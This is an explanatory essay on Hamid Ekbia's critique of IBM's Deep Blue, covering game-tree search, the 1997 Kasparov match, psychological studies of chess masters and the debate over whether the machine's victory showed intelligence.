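# Hamid Ekbia on Deep Blue: what a chess machine's victory shows about intelligence

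## The book, the match and why chess mattered to AI

Deep Blue was a chess-playing computer that IBM built in the 1990s. In May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match in New York. No reigning champion had lost a match to a computer under tournament conditions before. Eleven years later Hamid Ekbia, who taught information science and cognitive science at Indiana University, wrote about the machine in "Deep Blue: Supercomputing AI", a chapter of *Artificial Dreams* (2008), his critical history of artificial intelligence. "Supercomputing AI" is his label for the attempt to achieve intelligence through computing speed, with Deep Blue as his example. The chapter examines the powers of brute force and what, if anything, people learned about the mind from Kasparov's defeat. Brute force means choosing by quickly examining very large numbers of possibilities, with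 little selection among them.

### Ekbia and *Artificial Dreams*

Ekbia, born in 1955, trained as an engineer and then switched to cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists. He thought AI researchers had raised deep questions about the mind but tackled them hastily. He went on to the philosophy of science and to science studies, which examines how scientists actually work and argue, to understand those questions better. He stayed at Indiana until Syracuse University appointed him director of its Autonomous Systems Policy Institute in December 2022.

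In the preface, Ekbia thanks Douglas Hofstadter "first and foremost". Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana, is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a playful book about self-reference and minds that a friend gave Ekbia in the 1980s. Ekbia credits Hofstadter with inspiring his dream of understanding the mind and teaching him to distrust unfounded claims. Hofstadter holds that analogy is the core of thought, and Ekbia writes in his prologue that this may well be so. The last of the nine chapters in Ekbia's book is about Copycat, a program from Hofstadter's group that completes analogies between strings of letters. For example, if abc becomes abd, what should iijjkk become? Ekbia says he is not out to promote some approaches and debunk others, but he came to Deep Blue from a circle where no one regarded fast search as thinking.

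In *Artificial Dreams*, Ekbia aims to separate the AI dreams that people have realised, or could realise, from those that exist only in talk. He uses "dream" to mean something that "motivates inquiry, drives action, and invites commitment", and expressly rules out the sense of illusion or mere fantasy. He worries about dreams that survive because people keep describing their programs in the vocabulary of human thought, whatever the programs do. He thinks this temptation is built into a field that tries at once to make working systems, explain the mind, and describe the systems in psychological terms. He presents himself throughout as a friend of the field, and in the epilogue he describes his criticism as constructive, an attempt "to contribute, rather than refute".

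Each chapter examines one approach to AI through one or more systems. The book begins with GPS, the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s to simulate human problem-solving. Deep Blue comes next, and later chapters cover Cyc, a vast hand-built store of everyday knowledge, and Cog, a humanoid robot, among others. Ekbia repeatedly finds the champions of a new approach announcing that intelligence is nothing but X, or that it has nothing to do with Y. In his table of these slogans, the X for supercomputing is "speed of computation" and the Y is "human society". He argues that none of the slogans holds up in the real world, and that mainstream AI eventually absorbs the revolutions made in their name. The slogans are Ekbia's own summaries of an attitude, and an engineer could work on Deep Blue for years without believing that intelligence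 is nothing but speed.

### Chess as a test of machine thought

People used chess to argue about minds and machines long before there were computers. In the early nineteenth century, audiences paid to watch Maelzel's automaton, a supposed chess machine with a human master hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay to expose it, in which he tried to infer from its play how it worked. He reasoned that a true machine would always win, so the automaton, which sometimes lost, must be operated by a man. He was right about the man, but Shannon (1950) pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that this conclusion clearly doesn't follow from the losses, because a machine that always wins is far harder to build than one that sometimes wins.

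Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories and the founder of information theory, wrote the first paper to set out a detailed plan for a chess program. He admitted that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped that solving it would act as a "wedge" for problems that did matter in practice, such as routing telephone calls, translating between languages, making strategic decisions in simplified military operations, and even orchestrating a melody. Dietrich Prinz, who learned to program the Manchester computer at seminars that Alan Turing helped to give, wrote a program that solved mate-in-two chess problems, though more slowly than a person would. He similarly hoped that its methods might be useful for problems of structure and logistics.

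Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. Its rules and goal are sharply defined. It is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. Finally, people generally believe that playing chess well requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force us either to admit "the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow our concept of thinking.

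Nim is a simpler game than chess. Players take matches from piles, and a short calculation in binary arithmetic shows whether a position is won or lost, so a machine that applies the rule plays perfectly. No such formula is known for chess. In principle a player could still follow every line of play to the end and work backwards. But Shannon estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives around a thousand possibilities and a game of forty moves some 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked a million of these lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. So a chess player, human or machine, has to act on an estimate, which is a large part of why the game looked like a fair test of judgement.

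Shannon offered a choice about thinking, and a machine's victory does not settle it. Someone who watches a computer win may conclude that machines think or, with equal logic, that chess needed less thought than everyone had supposed. Which conclusion is right depends on how the machine found its moves and on what we meant by thinking to begin with, and we cannot learn either from the match score.

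As Turing divided the questions, a machine's success at chess would not settle whether a machine could converse like a person or have feelings. His essay on chess appeared in 1953 as part of *Digital Computers Applied to Games*, and Jack Copeland reprints it, with an introduction, in *The Essential Turing*. Turing broke the question of whether one could make a machine to play chess into several smaller ones, including whether it could obey the rules, solve set problems, play a reasonably good game and improve with experience. He then added two questions that he called "unconnected with chess": whether a machine could answer questions so well that nobody could tell its answers from a man's, and whether it could have feelings. He thought a machine could certainly play a reasonable game. He believed, without claiming a convincing argument, that a machine could learn from its games and could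 pass for a man in conversation. About feelings he wrote "I shall never know", and added that he could not be quite certain about other people's either.

Turing expected chess programming to help in the study of human thought, according to Copeland. He based his rules for choosing a move on watching himself play, and he called the result "a caricature of my own play", with oversights much like his own. Yet in the same essay he dismissed the popular saying that nobody can program a machine to play better than he plays himself, comparing it to the claim that no animal can swallow an animal heavier than itself. He pointed out that a machine might outplay its programmer simply because its speed let it look a move further ahead. These two ideas are in tension. If a machine imitates its programmer's thinking, we may learn something about that thinking from its play, but less so the more its strength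 comes from speed.

The boldest hopes came a few years later from Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wrote GPS and a chess program known by their initials as NSS. In 1958 they suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Simon had already forecast in 1957, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

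Being thirty years out on the date is a forgivable error. The larger hope had a more serious problem, because it assumed that there is only one way to play chess well. Its holders had little reason to examine that assumption while machines still played badly. If skilful play takes thought in people, and a machine can play skilfully only by doing what people do, then building the machine shows what thought is. Without the second condition, the conclusion doesn't follow. Shannon saw this in 1950. He complained that the simpler kinds of program relied too much on "brute force" calculation, and he wanted the machine to be selective about the lines it explored. But he did not want designers to build the strategy "in our own image" either. Because a computer is quick and accurate but bad at recognising things, he thought it should calculate a good deal more than a person does.

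### Hobbes and reckoning

Ekbia opens his chapter with a motto from Thomas Hobbes, "Reasoning is reckoning", and subtitles it "Hobbes' Numerical Dream". In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher argued that to reason is to add and subtract the consequences of names. If he was right, whoever reckons faster reasons better, or at least sooner, and faster hardware is the way to build an intelligent machine. This is probably why Ekbia begins with Hobbes. Deep Blue gave each position it examined a number and chose its moves by comparing the numbers, which follows the motto about as literally as any machine has. Hobbes even wrote that reason is "nothing but" reckoning, a phrase Ekbia also finds in the slogans of AI.

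The motto is an imperfect fit because Hobbes meant reckoning with words, with arithmetic as his model, and the "numerical" in the subtitle is Ekbia's. Ekbia probably doesn't endorse the motto, either. In the prologue he counts the Western rationalist tradition among the sources of AI's inherited assumptions, and years later at Syracuse he returned to the theme in the abstract of a guest lecture, *Let us Calculate*. The title echoes Leibniz's proposal that philosophers should settle their disputes by computation. In the abstract, he argues that the rationalist "logic of calculation" made AI thinkable but pushed reason into the background in favour of a narrow instrumental rationality, so he evidently thinks reason and calculation are different things. The lecture is about AI as a whole and came long after the book, so it supports this reading of the motto without proving it.

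### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Kasparov played two matches against Deep Blue. The first was in Philadelphia in February 1996, and the machine won the opening game. A 1997 commentary in the Washington Examiner calls this the first game a computer won against a world champion. That is correct for games at full tournament length, but Kasparov had already lost to programs in faster games. He won three of the remaining five games in Philadelphia and drew the other two, which gave him the match 4–2, a result also recorded by Bridle (2018) in *Inside the infinite imagination of a computer*.

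IBM's team brought a stronger machine to the rematch in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. Deep Blue won the sixth game and took the match 3½–2½, with a draw worth half a point to each side.

The match drew excited commentary despite the narrow margin. Van Gelder's *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* lists what people thought was at stake: Kasparov's pride, IBM's reputation and, "apparently", humanity's picture of itself as uniquely or supremely intelligent. Some of this was salesmanship. A reviewer in Quill & Quire (1997) credited IBM's publicity staff with making a media event out of something as dull as a chess tournament. Kasparov was calmer in 2010, when he wrote in The New York Review of Books that it had been his luck, "perhaps my bad luck", to be champion in the years when computers overtook human players.

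Commentators also disagreed about whether Deep Blue's victory was a success for AI. The Washington Examiner commentary argued that it was not, because AI meant getting a machine to emulate human thinking by teaching it to discriminate and recognize patterns. Machines built that way had failed at chess, according to the commentary, whereas Deep Blue merely calculated. Ekbia takes the other side in his title, which classes Deep Blue as AI and names its approach. Copeland attributes the great improvement in chess machines much more to better hardware than to progress in AI. Turing had hoped that chess programs would help explain how people think, but Copeland concludes that "little or nothing about human thought processes" appears to have come out of the series of projects that ended in Deep Blue.

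Ekbia acknowledges how big the event was. He suggests that chess, which he calls "the jewel in the crown of thought", may be as strict as any thinking people do, and he says they have now given it up to a machine they made. But he also calls Deep Blue "in a serious way, an experiment in AI and cognitive science", which is hard to reconcile with Copeland's verdict. The games in New York showed that a computer could beat the best human player in the world, and nobody now disputes that. It is much less obvious what a win at chess shows about the machine's mind or Kasparov's, and the answer depends first on how each of them chose a move.

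## How Deep Blue chose a move, and how people choose one

Ekbia starts his discussion of Deep Blue with the standard techniques of computer chess, which are decades older than the machine, and some aspects of human chess. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) describes a typical chess program as having one part that represents the board and lists the moves, another that searches through lines of play, and a third that scores positions. Deep Blue had all three, and was special mostly for how much of each its builders put into hardware.

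### Searching the tree

A program begins by listing the legal moves. For each move, it works out the new position and lists the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those replies, and so on. Programmers call this branching structure a game tree and measure its depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. An average position offers about 35 moves, according to *Human Thinking vs. Computer Processing*, slightly more than Shannon's estimate of 30.

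Because the program can't follow the tree to the end of the game, it has to stop somewhere and estimate who is winning. It does this with an evaluation function, a formula that gives a chess position a numerical score. In the version Shannon sketched in 1950, a queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The program takes the difference between the two sides' totals, subtracts half a point for each extra weak pawn it has, and adds a tenth of a point for each extra legal move. For example, a side that is a knight up and two pawns down, with one more weak pawn than its opponent but ten more legal moves, scores 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

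Such a score can be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If a queen has just taken a defended pawn, the formula shows a gain of one point, although the opponent is about to take the queen. Programs therefore usually play out the captures and score the position only when it is quiet.

The program then uses minimax to turn the scores into a choice. It chooses the move with the best outcome, assuming that the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose it is considering two moves, A and B. The opponent has two replies to A, which lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to the program. The opponent will pick the first, so A is worth 3. If the replies to B are worth 2 and 9, B is worth only 2, and the program plays A.

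The Washington Examiner commentary gets this step wrong. In its account, Deep Blue scored billions of final positions and made the move that led to the one with the highest score. A program that worked like that would choose B because it could lead to the 9, but any competent opponent would then make the move that leads to the 2.

Alpha-beta pruning saves work by skipping lines of play that cannot change minimax's choice. In the example, the program searches A first and finds that A guarantees at least 3. It then searches B and finds that the first reply is worth 2. B is therefore worth at most 2, because the opponent can always choose that reply. The program drops B without examining the 9, or any other replies there might be, and chooses A, as it would have after a full search.

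The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had started with B, it would have needed both replies to find that B was worth 2, and then both replies to A, because neither the 3 nor the 5 would have ruled A out. Marsland mentions that a program that generates all its moves at once can sort them and try the most promising ones first. It can guess which moves are promising from a shallower search or from simple rules, such as trying captures early.

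With 35 moves in every position, a tree of six plies has 35⁶ end positions, or about 1.84 billion. If the program always examines the best move first, alpha-beta pruning cuts this to 35³ + 35³ − 1, or 85,749. The reduction is large because the program needs only one good reply to reject a bad move, though it must check every reply to the move it chooses. It therefore branches fully at only about half the levels of the tree, and can search roughly twice as deep with the same amount of computation. No program orders moves this well in practice, because it would have to know the best move in each position before searching.

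### The machine of 1997

The Deep Blue that beat Kasparov was an IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 special chess chips. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that these 480 chips supplied most of the computing power. Each one was close to a complete chess machine, with its own move generator, evaluation function and alpha-beta search. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu, who built Deep Blue, described how it divided the search in their 2002 paper *Deep Blue*. One processor searched the first few plies and handed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a little further and left the last few plies to the chips.

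The builders' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on chip design, give an average speed of 200 million positions a second, the number journalists usually repeat. At that rate the machine could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, roughly the average time for a move. According to the 2002 paper, Deep Blue came close to 200 million in quiet positions but reached only about 100 million in sharp ones, and it averaged 126 million over its longer searches in the match. That average amounts to about 23 billion positions in three minutes.

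Without alpha-beta pruning, 36 billion positions would cover only six plies and a little over half of the seventh. With ideal pruning, searching twelve plies takes fewer than four billion positions. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu found that a three-minute search covered about twelve plies in full, so pruning roughly doubled the depth that speed alone would have given.

Deep Blue also searched more deeply along lines that looked forced or critical, for example where a player had only one good reply, and it followed some of these far beyond twelve plies. Chess players do something similar when they follow a series of checks and captures to its end but only glance at a quiet alternative.

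In some positions the machine hardly needed to search. Grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin, had prepared an opening book by hand, with a move for each of about 4,000 positions. Once a game left the book, a database of 700,000 games between strong players influenced the machine's choices. For endgames, it had tables with the correct result for every position of five pieces or fewer, and for some with six.

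The evaluation function was far more elaborate than Shannon's. The chips recognised about 8,000 features of a position, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated facts about a king's safety, and the team set most of the values by hand. According to the Hot Chips slides, the designers wanted to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, add terms for every known weakness of chess computers, and leave connections for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared.

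### Search size and playing strength

When Hsu designed Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, one of his original goals was to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle about a thousand times faster. Belle, a special-purpose chess computer from Bell Laboratories, had already given people reason to expect a lot from speed. In 1980 it won a playoff for the world computer championship so convincingly that *Computer Chess and Search* calls the result perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. AI researchers were slow to accept this idea.

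The next champion, Cray Blitz, had once been a selective program. It used a quick evaluation to discard some moves in every position, much as Shannon had wanted, but the time this saved was often not worth the risk of discarding a good move. When its programmers got a faster computer, they stopped discarding moves and still kept much of the chess knowledge that took the program a long time to compute.

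Ekbia includes a graph of this relation, which plots the level of computer chess against the size of the tree that a program searches in a three-minute move. Each further ply makes the tree 35 times larger, or about six times larger with ideal pruning. If every ply adds about the same amount of strength, the tree must grow by the same factor for each equal gain in strength. Hsu's thousandfold increase in speed would add about two plies without pruning, and almost four with ideal pruning.

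A rising curve is good evidence that programmers could turn speed into strength for as long as the hardware kept improving, but weaker evidence that speed alone caused the gains. If the points represent programs from different years, the later programs probably had better evaluation functions and opening books as well as larger search trees. Only a comparison of the same program at different speeds would separate these causes. The curve also holds only for programs. No person can examine a million positions in three minutes, yet Kasparov kept the 1997 match close.

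### What strong players do differently

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how people choose chess moves. *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* recounts that he gave positions to grandmasters and to weaker but still strong players, and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters found better moves and found them faster, but the two groups mentioned a similar number of moves, and de Groot found no large difference in how deeply they searched. The grandmasters spent their time on good moves, while the weaker players worked out the consequences of bad ones. Later researchers have criticised his small sample, his statistics and his choice of participants, and people can't report everything they think. Still, if the grandmasters had played better because they searched much more, de Groot would probably have noticed.

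De Groot did find a difference in memory. He showed players a position from a game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, and scores dropped sharply below master level.

Herbert Simon, who had predicted that a computer would be chess champion by 1967, took up this experiment with the psychologist William Chase. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), they tested a master, a good club player and a beginner on positions from published games and on boards where the same pieces stood on random squares. After looking at a middle-game position of about 25 pieces for five seconds, the master placed 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. In endgames, which have fewer pieces and less structure, the scores were about eight, seven and four. On the random boards, the master's advantage disappeared,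 and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master's better memory was limited to the kinds of positions that occur in real games.

The master in this experiment did worse than de Groot's masters. He complained that a few positions looked unreasonable and that he couldn't get the "sense" of a position in the middle of an exchange, where a simple evaluation function also goes wrong. On nine quieter positions from master games, he got 81% of the pieces right, against 49% for the club player and 33% for the beginner. He recognised four of the nine games, but this made almost no difference to his score.

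Chase and Simon thought that players remember a position in chunks, familiar groups of pieces that they store as single items. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they filmed the same players copying a position that stayed in view. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces they had taken in at a single glance, so Chase and Simon treated a longer pause in the memory test as the boundary between two chunks. Pieces within a chunk tended to defend each other, stand next to each other or share a colour and type. Pieces on either side of a boundary had these relations about as often as they would by chance.

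The master's chunks were larger, especially the first ones he recalled, which averaged 3.8 pieces against 2.6 for the club player and 2.4 for the beginner. More than three quarters of his chunks were of three very common types: chains of pawns, the usual arrangements around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour. He also recalled more chunks than the others, nearly eight on average against five or six, which Chase and Simon had not expected. They suggested that he might organise chunks into larger structures, or fill in some pieces from his general knowledge of where pieces usually stand.

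Three players is a very small sample, and only one was a master, but the main result has held up. Other researchers have found several times that masters group pieces into larger units, and a common estimate is that a master knows some 50,000 of these chunks. The result for random boards needs correcting, because Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined many studies and found that experts keep some advantage on random material. They argue that this supports chunk theory, since a few small familiar groups will turn up by chance on any shuffled board.

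Chase and Simon proposed a link between remembering positions and finding good moves in them. In their theory, practice turns slow, deliberate reasoning into fast perception, so a master who claims to "see" the right move is describing the experience accurately. A familiar pattern brings to mind the kinds of move that tend to work there. Masters still look ahead, but they also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine, and those patterns suggest which moves to consider next.

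Players who specialise in particular openings provide better evidence for the connection. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports that these players remembered positions and solved problems much better when the positions came from their own openings. The difference was so large that a grandmaster outside familiar openings played only like a master. A change of opening should matter much less if general calculating ability explained most of chess skill.

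### How well "brute force" fits

Kasparov wrote in The New York Review of Books that Deep Blue won with "brute number-crunching force". This is a mostly fair description of the search. Deep Blue examined more positions in a second than a person could in a lifetime of chess, and it covered the first dozen or so plies with almost no judgement about which moves deserved attention. Alpha-beta pruning added little judgement, because it discards only lines that cannot affect the result. Deep Blue also searched critical lines more deeply, which was a real form of selection, but it did so on top of a very broad search.

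But the term leaves out much of the machine. The designers wrote "Chip speed is secondary" on their slides, which they could say partly because they had 480 chips. They also spent years on the evaluation function, and Campbell, Hoane and Hsu credited the victory to the complex evaluation and uneven search as well as the amount of searching. Without a good way to score positions, a deep search mostly leads to positions the program has misjudged. Deep Blue's evaluation function stored knowledge from chess books, grandmasters and engineers as thousands of numerical values.

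But the machine used this knowledge differently from a person. A master uses knowledge at the start to pick out a few moves, and never considers nearly all the others. Deep Blue applied most of its knowledge at the end of the search, to score the positions it had already reached. It had to reach billions of them because the 8,000 features could not pick out the two or three moves worth considering.

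## What Ekbia says the match shows about intelligence

Ekbia blames much of AI's trouble on its attempt to do three things at once. It tries to build systems that work, which he calls its engineering practice; to explain the human mind and behaviour, which he calls its scientific practice; and to describe machines in psychological terms, which he calls its discursive practice. The sociologist Steve Hoffman, writing in 2015 about university AI laboratories, also traced a lasting tension in the field to its beginnings, when some people hoped for a general science of intelligence and others were absorbed in the practical work of programming.

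### Performing and explaining

An engineer's system succeeds if it works. Ekbia thinks a theory of the mind has to do much more, because people don't merely function. They also look for truth, follow rules, pursue goals and care about goodness and beauty, and a theory of human behaviour has to make sense of that. Herbert Simon, by contrast, thought that we need not distinguish science from engineering in AI, and that you explained a piece of thinking by writing a program that did it. Ekbia quotes his 1995 remark that "the moment of truth is a running program".

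Psychological language is supposed to connect the engineering with the science. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, admitted in 1838 that he was almost forced to use the same words for his machine's operations and the mind's because the two were so alike. Ekbia objects to people using this analogy without noticing how vague it is, though not to the analogy itself.

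A programmer might say that a chess program "knows" its king is in danger. This may mean that a number in the program falls when pawns near the king disappear. A reader who plays chess will think of something richer, perhaps the unease of watching an attack build. The word "knows" makes the number look like an explanation of that unease, which it is not.

Ekbia argues that such language widens the gap between engineering and science by adding layers of metaphor and terminology. Elsewhere in the prologue he claims, more mildly, that it makes gaps seem smaller than they are. That claim is easier to support. To show that the language widens the gap, he would need cases where it led researchers to do worse science.

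Ekbia draws these distinctions for AI in general, but they apply easily to Deep Blue. It was built to win at chess and it won, so the engineering succeeded. But the studies by de Groot and by Chase and Simon suggest that it did not explain anything about human chess, because masters choose their moves so differently.

This standard predates the match. Newell and Simon insisted in 1958 that a program should make good moves for the right reasons, according to Ensmenger's history of computer chess, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011). They valued computer chess as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes". Deep Blue's builders made no such attempt. Ensmenger cites Ekbia's book among the works that found the machine's brute-force approach too narrowly focused to suggest any general intelligence.

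Still, we can learn something about chess from a machine that doesn't explain human thinking. After the first match, in 1996, Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought". He added that Kasparov might well be a deep thinker, but that a chess player could bypass deep thinking, as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. This is a real discovery about chess, and it took a machine to make it convincing, but we understand Kasparov's thinking no better than before.

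### "Nothing but" speed

Ekbia's table of slogans covers eight approaches to AI. The slogan for connectionists, who build networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons, is that intelligence is nothing but neuron-like computation and has nothing to do with symbols and rules. The slogan for the newer school of robotics is that intelligence is nothing but physical interaction and has nothing to do with representation. Ekbia compares these movements to the anarchists of the late nineteenth century, who meant to abolish power with sudden shocks but mostly ended up in one of the older political camps.

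Most of the things dismissed in the slogans mattered to some other school of AI. But no school in the table defends human society, which is dismissed in the supercomputing slogan. That entry seems to reflect something Ekbia thinks the engineers forgot rather than a position anyone argued for.

Deep Blue relied on stored chess knowledge as well as speed, so "nothing but speed" is an incomplete description of it. Much of that knowledge came from human society. Players had recorded their games in a standard notation for generations, so the builders had a database of games to give the machine. According to Ensmenger, workable methods of scoring positions already existed by the 1950s because people used them to teach and analyse the game. Programmers could also try to raise their programs' ratings and find opponents at tournaments.

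Someone who believed the slogan could accept all these facts. They could reply that society supplied the records and the grandmasters, but the machine chose its moves by computing, without anyone having to consult society. How a skill developed is a separate question from how it is used. Ekbia's account of the history is well supported, but to reach a conclusion about intelligence itself, he needs the further claim that a system cannot be intelligent without taking part in a society, and a chess match can't establish that claim.

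### The match as an experiment

Ekbia also calls the match a scientific event, one that exposes features of scientific work that are harder to see in an ordinary laboratory experiment. His examples are the role of metaphor in scientific thinking, the relation between theory and practice, and the effect of cultural and material conditions on what science produces.

The match was a poor experiment by laboratory standards. Six games against one opponent were too few even to give the machine a chess rating. Nobody can run the experiment again, because IBM refused Kasparov a rematch and dismantled Deep Blue. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, IBM also held back the detailed logs until after the decommissioning. Analysts who then studied the logs found that the machine had made several big mistakes. Ensmenger complains that IBM never revealed Deep Blue's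 workings to the satisfaction of researchers, which is a little harsh, since the builders published a long technical description in 2002.

Deep Blue won by a single point, so the match is also weak evidence that it was the better player. But Ekbia is more interested in how people came to run this experiment rather than another, and Ensmenger's history has a lot of evidence about that.

When the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time for correspondence chess in 1965, he called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Drosophila is the fruit fly that geneticists breed because it is small, simple and quick to multiply. Simon put the comparison into print in 1973, and by the end of the decade it was common. Researchers used it to mean that chess was a convenient, simple system for studying larger questions.

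Ensmenger takes the comparison further than they did. Historians of genetics have found that the choice of the fly shaped the science. Because the fly suited research on how traits pass from parents to offspring, that research flourished while scientists neglected embryology. Ensmenger argues that chess had a similar effect on AI, by favouring minimax and deep search over other methods and problems.

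Material conditions favored minimax. It was easy to program and kept working when people modified it. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program into 1,024 bytes of memory. Faster hardware allowed deeper searches, so the programs improved year after year without anyone needing a new idea.

Culture also drew AI research toward chess. When the Lighthill Report, a critical review sponsored by the British government, led to cuts in AI funding in the 1970s, chess researchers could point to ratings and tournament wins, while people working on language had nothing comparable to show. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Ensmenger thinks the prize sped up the field's narrowing focus on machines that could defeat people.

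John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was unhappy with where this had led. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a review in *Science* a month after the match, he called Deep Blue's victory the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and "a major sporting event". He thought the enormous amount of computing it needed showed how poorly people understood the principles of AI. He compared computer chess to what genetics would be if researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

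McCarthy's complaint bears directly on theory and practice. Simon considered a running program the decisive test, and by 1997 one had beaten the world chess champion. Building a machine may well be a good way to understand that machine, but Deep Blue's builders, who understood it thoroughly, gave psychologists no new account of how anyone plays chess.

By 2011, Ensmenger writes, "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared". His evidence is much better for the modest claim that tournaments rewarded winning, so programmers kept doing whatever won, than for the bolder claim that chess drew researchers away from more productive ideas. Some of those ideas might have failed anyway, and the slow progress in language processing suggests that other problems were harder.

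### Who called Deep Blue intelligent?

Psychological language can cover a gap between what a machine does and what people claim for it only if someone has made such a claim. But IBM, in the list of frequently asked questions on its website for the matches, answered no to the question of whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence.

The computer scientist Richard Korf thought IBM's denial that Deep Blue used AI was wrong and bad for the field. In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, Korf (1997) observed that IBM seemed to equate AI with the simulation of human thinking, and that its answer was right by that definition. But AI had always included methods that no psychologist would find plausible, and Korf argued that Deep Blue's main method, minimax, deserved the name as much as any. It was also one of the oldest. Minimax came from the game theory of the 1940s, and AI researchers added evaluation functions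 and alpha-beta pruning in the 1950s.

Korf suspected that IBM avoided the label "AI" because it had become an embarrassment and the company wanted more pleasant associations for its marketing. AI researchers had promised too much, including a computer chess champion within ten years. IBM did give some credit to "expert systems", programs that apply rules gathered from specialists, and cited the opening book as an example. Korf pointed out that the opening book was a table of moves with no rules in it. He thought "expert systems" just sounded better to the public.

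The people who did claim more are hard to identify. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports that "some scientists" hailed the victory as a landmark on the way to human-level machine intelligence, and The New Atlantis' *The Human Checkmate* attributes a similar reaction to "extreme proponents" of AI. Both descriptions are vague and secondhand. The AI researcher Drew McDermott, whose criticism of the field Ekbia names as a model for his own, called Deep Blue only a "little bit" intelligent in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*

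The jacket of a book by Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who helped arrange the matches, ranked Deep Blue's victory above Orville Wright's first flight and the moon landing. That very large claim compares the victory to other engineering achievements, which nobody thinks explained the mind.

The press was less careful about the difference. *Newsweek* put "The Brain's Last Stand" on its cover, and both Ensmenger and Kasparov later quoted the headline as a reaction to the defeat. But the issue was dated 5 May 1997, six days before the final game, so the magazine had framed the match as a contest between brain and machine before anyone knew who would win. Writers describing the victory easily adopted that framing. Ensmenger writes that the victory would seem to be an incontrovertible validation of computer chess as an approach to AI, citing Bloomfield and Vurdubakis's *IBM's chess players*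 (2008), among others, before he begins to dispute that impression.

Ekbia proposes to judge an AI project by how well what it does, what it signifies and what its makers claim for it match. A modest system can therefore be more promising than a grand one whose makers exaggerate. By this measure IBM's engineers do rather well, because they built a machine to win at chess and said that it wasn't AI. The company is harder to judge. Ekbia blames researchers and authors who do nothing to stop people from reading too much into a program. IBM did try to discourage this on a web page, but it also staged and promoted a contest that encouraged it, and gained publicity as a result.

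Kasparov ended up close to IBM's position. Fortune (2018) reported that he told an audience people had expected the day a machine beat the strongest human player to be "the dawn of artificial intelligence". But he said Deep Blue was only as intelligent as an alarm clock, although it was "good enough to perform, to win this match". Here Kasparov clearly draws Ekbia's distinction between performing and thinking.

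### Kasparov and the bug

During the match, Kasparov may have thought differently. In the best-known story about the match, he took a programming error for a sign of deep intelligence, which sounds like an example of what Ekbia calls the Generalized Eliza Effect. Eliza was a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and some users felt it understood them. Ekbia uses the term for the ability of AI systems, often exaggerated, to delude the casual observer.

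The story involves two moves in two games. Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue was losing. On its 44th move it moved a rook to a square where it did no good, Kasparov pushed a pawn to within one step of becoming a queen, and the game was over. Murray Campbell told UALR Public Radio (2014) that the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, and at the last second it switched to a completely different one.

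Feng-hsiung Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue* gives a similar account, which a poster called BB+ quotes in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*. According to Hsu, the same bug had already made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training match. Joseph Hoane fixed it that night, after it had troubled the team for over a month.

The move that made Kasparov suspect cheating came in the second game. ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* identifies it as Deep Blue's 36th move and distinguishes it from the buggy move at the end of the first game. Other accounts confuse the two. TIME suggests that the move Kasparov put down to cheating may have been the glitch. Klint Finley does much the same in *Wired*, and quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's description of "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead". This can't be the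 buggy move, because Deep Blue was about to resign at the end of the first game and was not ahead.

Accounts of the bug also differ in detail. Finley, following the statistician Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*, writes that the machine could not select a move and picked one at random. Hsu and Campbell both say that it had selected a move and then played a different one. Their version is probably better because they were both there and they agree, although Campbell is also Silver's source.

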